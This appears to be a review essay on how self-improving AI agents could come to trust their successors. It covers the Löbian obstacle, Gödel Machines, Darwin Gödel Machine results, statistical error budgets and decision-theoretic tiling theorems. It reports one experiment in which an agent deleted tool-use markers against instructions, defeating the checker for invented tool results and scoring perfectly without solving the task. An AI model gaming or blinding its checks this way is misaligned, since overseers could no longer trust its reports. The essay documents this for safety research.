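Fallenstein answered that this last idea was where work on the Löbian obstacle had started. Steinhardt trusted the rule because he believed a modification with a proof of safety is safe. The agent needs the same belief about its successor's proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that belief. The first agent also can't check the millionth agent in detail, because the 999,999th will design it on principles the first may not understand. The first agent has to rely on a general argument that safe agents build only safe agents.

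Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that it was reliable enough. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected it to lose its values or stop working, unless it calculated how much confidence each change required, in which case it would give up long before the billionth. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes.

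Steinhardt did not think this example captured their disagreement. He mainly objected that the case for studying Löb's theorem was abstract, while every concrete example from his own work suggested the opposite. Fallenstein replied that toy models were the only examples available because nobody could yet write down a real AI of the relevant kind.

### The arithmetic of a billion changes

Suppose the emulation plans a billion changes and accepts a 1% risk that at least one of them is fatal. If every change is equally risky, each can have at most about a 1 in 100 billion chance of being fatal. If the risk per change were 1 in a billion, the emulation would have a 37% chance of surviving them all, and if it were 1 in a million, the emulation would almost certainly die.

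To show by testing alone that its judgment is this good, the emulation would have to try it on sample changes. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 billion independent trials without a fatal mistake, or 300 for every change it plans to make. Under the uniform prior, 99 billion clean trials would give a 99% chance that the next billion will be clean too. In either case, the emulation also has to recognise its fatal mistakes, and a short trial might not reveal a slow drift in its values.

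These figures assume that each change carries an independent risk. If the emulation had evidence making it 99% certain that its method never approves a fatal change, the total risk would be at most 1%, however many changes it made. A general proof limits the total risk in this way, and so does any other good evidence that the method has no faults.

The number of tests needed also depends on how often a fatal change causes a failure. If every fatal change makes the new version fail at least one test in ten, its chance of passing 241 independent tests is below 1 in 100 billion. Testing a billion versions this way would still take 241 billion tests, but the emulation could make its first change after only 241. Steinhardt had argued in an earlier discussion that there are better ways to verify a property probabilistically than running many independent trials, and Freivalds' check is one example.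 Fallenstein did not see how such methods could verify, for instance, that a distant successor would avoid running simulations that happened to contain suffering beings.

Some mistakes can be undone. If an independent check catches and reverses all but one in 1,000 harmful changes, the emulation's own judgment can be wrong as often as once in 100 million changes, and 300 million trials would be enough to show that it stays within that limit. Making fewer changes also reduces the number of trials needed. A plan with 1,000 changes would need 300,000 trials, although larger changes are probably harder to judge.

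I think Fallenstein's argument succeeds against an agent that tests each change from the outside, has no general reason to trust its method, and cannot undo a change. The argument does not show that formal proof is the only alternative.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Ten years before this dispute, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the initial program acts in the world, and another searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designer knows about the environment. The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which may also replace the searcher.

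Leaving the code alone means continuing to search, so the comparison covers any better rewrite the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for an alternative. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which is not quite enough because consistent axioms can prove falsehoods. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The machine needs true axioms, including axioms about its hardware and environment, for which the evidence is inductive.

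Schmidhuber also lets the machine learn about itself by observation. It can read part of its own memory at a given moment and add what it finds to its list of theorems, without deriving it from the initial state. He notes that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output.

The machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. Schmidhuber suggests that some proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time it takes to rewrite it. But if a rewrite is useful only because the new searcher's proofs will be reliable, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the idea could not feasibly be implemented until agents based on powerful language models appeared.

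### Replacing the proof with tests

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement of proof because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a tool for running tests could confuse a coding agent in some settings, even though it might seem certain to help.

Each agent in the system consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Only the code changes from one agent to the next. The first agent can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can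 still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench, where the tasks are changes to real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. On SWE-bench, new agents first attempted 10 tasks. Those that passed this stage attempted another 50, and the most promising went on to 140 more. After 80 rounds, the best agents had improved a great deal, and much of the improvement carried over to other models and tasks.

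| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the new model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The full system also did better than two controls. In the first, the initial agent made all the modifications, so better agents could not help produce later ones. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder.

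A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a sampling error of roughly 7 percentage points either way. The overall gain on SWE-bench is much larger, but the effect of a single change may not be. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. The results with new models and new tasks are therefore better evidence of real improvement than the scores the system used for selection.

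Even a perfect record on 200 tasks would only show that the failure rate was probably below 1.5%. But the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need every change to be safe. Its agents run in isolated environments with time limits, earlier versions remain in the archive, and the agents can't edit the procedure that manages the archive. Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. The system can recover from a mistake as long as the isolation works and the tests reveal the problem.

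In another experiment, an agent got a perfect test score without solving the problem. The language model sometimes wrote out results from a tool it had never run, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. They inserted special markers into the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, a checking program counted this as an invented result. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by removing invented results from the output. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the checking program had nothing to detect.

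Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents, and agents cheated this way more often when it was not hidden. The researchers tested each agent on only three tasks, but more tasks would not have exposed this agent, just as more laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen's cars. They report finding no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

### Later systems

An agent that scores well is not always good at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, therefore rates each agent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that it adds up the whole family's successes and failures and draws an estimated success rate from the resulting probability distribution. With one choice of settings, this is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*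 (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true family-wide rating would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has only an estimate of that rating from a limited number of tests.

Liu and colleagues built a version in which agents learn from comparisons. An agent may compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. With the model fixed as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same code scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also proved that comparisons make a successful repair more likely, but only in a simplified mathematical model where every comparison gives sound evidence about which parts are faulty.

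Some newer designs let more of the system change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves a reviewer agent together with the coding agents it reviews. The reviewer gives an early signal before the full benchmark test, which still provides an outside check. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the agent can also edit the procedure that produces later modifications, so a mistake in that procedure can affect every later change.

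*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that a single fixed program could simulate even a system that edits its own improvement procedure, provided the system's model and other outside resources stay the same. In principle, evidence about that program could therefore cover the whole chain of successors. In practice, nobody has evidence that general, and testing the first few agents covers only the beginning of a very long run.

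*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) addresses the problem of accumulating errors. The system accepts an update only if there is statistical evidence that it is an improvement, and it divides a fixed total risk of error among the updates. For example, it could allow a 0.5% risk for the first update, 0.25% for the second, and half as much for each one after that. The total would never reach 1%, but the risk allowed for the 30th update would be less than 1 in 100 billion.

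Meeting such a strict limit takes far fewer tests when the question is only whether the average score has risen. If the system compares the old and new agents on about 5,100 randomly chosen tasks, a standard inequality implies that a useless update has at most a 1 in 100 billion chance of appearing at least 10 percentage points better. But 5,100 runs without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,700. An agent could therefore be almost certain that every update had raised its average score and still know very little about rare disasters. *Statistical Gödel Machines* also acknowledges that its short demonstration does not show whether the error limits hold over a long series of updates.

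### The button that nobody presses

An agent that hands control to a successor also depends on that successor's successors. In the procrastination paradox, each day's version of an agent trusts the next version's proofs and leaves the pressing of a button to that version, so the button is never pressed.

Yudkowsky reports in *The Procrastination Paradox* a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about where such reasoning goes wrong. If every theory in an endless series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then the theories can be true only of structures that contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary whole numbers. An agent using such a theory may correctly derive that someone will press the button on some day, but that day's number can be one of the extra ones, in which case the day never comes.

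A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the problem hard to take seriously, because many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such situations seem unlikely. Still, the paradox is a reason to be wary of trust that nobody ever has to justify by acting.

Doubt about later versions can also prevent the paradox. If leaving the button to them has even a one-in-a-million chance of failing, an agent that cares only about getting it pressed will press it today. But if waiting has a small advantage, such as a day's rest, the agent may accept that risk, and every later version may do the same.

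Inductive evidence can help, depending on the prior. Suppose the agent knows that 1,000 earlier versions have waited, and assumes that each version presses the button with the same unknown probability. Under the uniform prior, it gives tomorrow's version a 1,001/1,002 chance of waiting too. Yet it remains certain that some version will eventually press, just as an observer with that prior is certain that every running program will halt. If the agent had instead started with a 1% probability that no version ever presses, 1,000 waits would have raised this to 91%, giving it a good reason to press the button itself.

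### Trusting one's choices for a fixed number of steps

A logical inductor learns to expect its later beliefs to be accurate, but an agent also has to decide whether to let its later self choose. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result about this for an agent that makes an endless series of choices between 0 and 1, where a known formula gives the value of every possible series. On each turn, the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate which choice will lead to the better outcome, given that the agent will also make the later choices.

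Eisenstat compared this with handing the next k choices to another efficient program. For any fixed k, the agent's expected benefit from doing so shrinks to zero or becomes negative in the long run. The proof first shows that the agent trusts itself for one step, then uses this to show that it trusts itself for two, and so on up to k.

The theorem assumes that the agent expects "whatever I choose" to be as good as the particular action it picks, even after a period in which another program made the choices. This concerns the agent's competence in situations it does not normally reach. The assumption also holds only approximately, and looking further ahead requires more assumptions of this kind. If the assumptions needed to look k steps ahead become accurate on day 2^k, the agent can trust itself for ten steps from day 1,024 onwards. But if it tries to look n steps ahead on day n, the assumptions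 it needs will not be accurate until day 2^n.

The theorem also applies only if the other program chooses without observing the world or consulting the inductor's probabilities. The agent can then calculate all the program's choices in advance. A successor worth building will usually be much harder to predict.

### Actions that nobody takes

A more basic difficulty with using induction for rewrites is that an agent never observes the consequences of actions it doesn't take. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) illustrates this with the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take 5 or 10 and its utility is the amount it takes divided by 10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its utility for each action, then chooses the action with the higher estimate, but it can end up taking 5 forever.

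Suppose one trader in the inductor's market holds most of the money and bets that if the agent takes 10, its utility will be close to 0. The agent then estimates 0.5 for taking 5 and about 0 for taking 10, so it takes 5. The bet applied only if the agent took 10, so the market cancels it and the trader loses nothing. The same thing can happen on every later turn. The inductor accurately forecasts what actually happens, but the agent keeps acting on a false forecast about taking 10 and so never tests it.

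Eisenstat pointed out in a comment that proof can solve this example, because the agent's utility follows from its action by a simple formula. The example represents cases where the agent can't derive an action's consequences and has to learn them from experience, but has no experience of the action it didn't take.

One remedy is to try every action occasionally. Garrabrant's modified agent takes an action whenever the inductor assigns a probability below some small ε to the agent taking it. The agent then learns to take 10 almost all the time. But experimenting is dangerous if a single action can be disastrous. An agent that experimented in one of every 1,000 decisions about rewriting itself would make about a million experimental rewrites in a billion decisions. To keep the total risk at 1%, each could have at most a 1 in 100 million chance of being fatal.

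An experiment may also have different consequences from a deliberate choice. Garrabrant changes the utility to

(amount taken + 100 × P(the agent takes 5)) / 1,000,

where P is the inductor's forecast before the agent acts. If the agent always took 5, the forecast would approach 1 and its utility would approach 0.105. In an experiment, though, the forecast is already fixed, so taking 10 always gives 0.005 more than taking 5. The agent therefore learns to take 10, the forecast of 5 falls close to 0, and its usual utility is only about 0.01. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards those it expects to give up a smaller prize.

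Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by running each new agent on test tasks, so they can observe rewrites that the system may later abandon. But the agents face only those tasks, so the tests show little about what a rewritten agent would do if people relied on it for other work or tried to predict its behaviour.

### When a probabilistic agent keeps its own design

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to replace itself with an agent of another design. It builds on Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance.

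Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that expects to refuse later therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

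Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this problem. The agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately, while in the later UDT 1.1 it chooses a policy at the start that covers every possible observation.

Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes Policy Fairness, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. Any behaviour that results from self-modification could also come from a policy without it, and the two policies are then equally good. But this agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision whose outcome it doesn't know.

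UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect but can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, an agent might choose twice between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, red looks better each time, and it may get only $5.

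The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it must look at least as good to the agent as the action the agent would take. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable" to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Trust follows almost directly from this assumption, so the theorem does little to explain how an agent could come to trust itself.

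Their third theorem uses five assumptions that require the agent to reason about how it makes decisions.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force a further modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Forcing an action has the same value as taking it without being forced |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent values "whichever later action is best" at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was |
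| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of actions |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule, but need not know what it will choose |

The proof compares three values:

forcing a later action ≤ the best pair of actions ≤ acting now and leaving the later choice open.

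The first inequality holds because a forced action is one way to fill a place in the pair. The second holds because the agent knows that its rule will make the later choice, expects the result to belong to the best pair, and values it accordingly. The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing a particular later action. Unlike the proof for UDT 1.1, this one applies to an agent that does not know which later action it will take.

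Demski and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. Faith in Joint Argmax resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to requiring the agent to predict its successor. The approach also severely limits self-modification, and Demski and colleagues expect some limits to remain even in better theorems. An agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it cannot fully learn how good the change was.

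Two of the assumptions also require complete certainty. A real agent has to allow that it might not follow its rule, perhaps because of a hardware fault, and even tiny probabilities of failure matter over a billion steps. The theorems do not show that an agent is safe, since an agent with a harmful goal could satisfy the same assumptions and keep that goal.

Demski and colleagues want to extend their results to logical inductors. One difficulty is that an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Garrabrant identified a similar problem in 2017, when he observed that nobody knew how to combine updateless decisions with uncertainty about mathematics. Demski and colleagues suggest several further conditions on the inductor's beliefs and conjecture that these would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

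In 2026, Demski began using logical inductors to study when people can justifiably trust an AI system. The work uses logical induction to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and an AI system's improvement over time. Demski took an existing account of when one reasoner should defer to another and applied it to inductors. Claude produced proofs for Lean to check in this project, and Demski was still working through the results.

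Demski has listed several gaps in the approach. It does not account for updateless reasoning, and an agent using it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It leaves out self-fulfilling forecasts, although trusting a successor may change what the successor does. It also addresses only whether an AI system has been given the right objective, not whether training would produce a system that pursues it.
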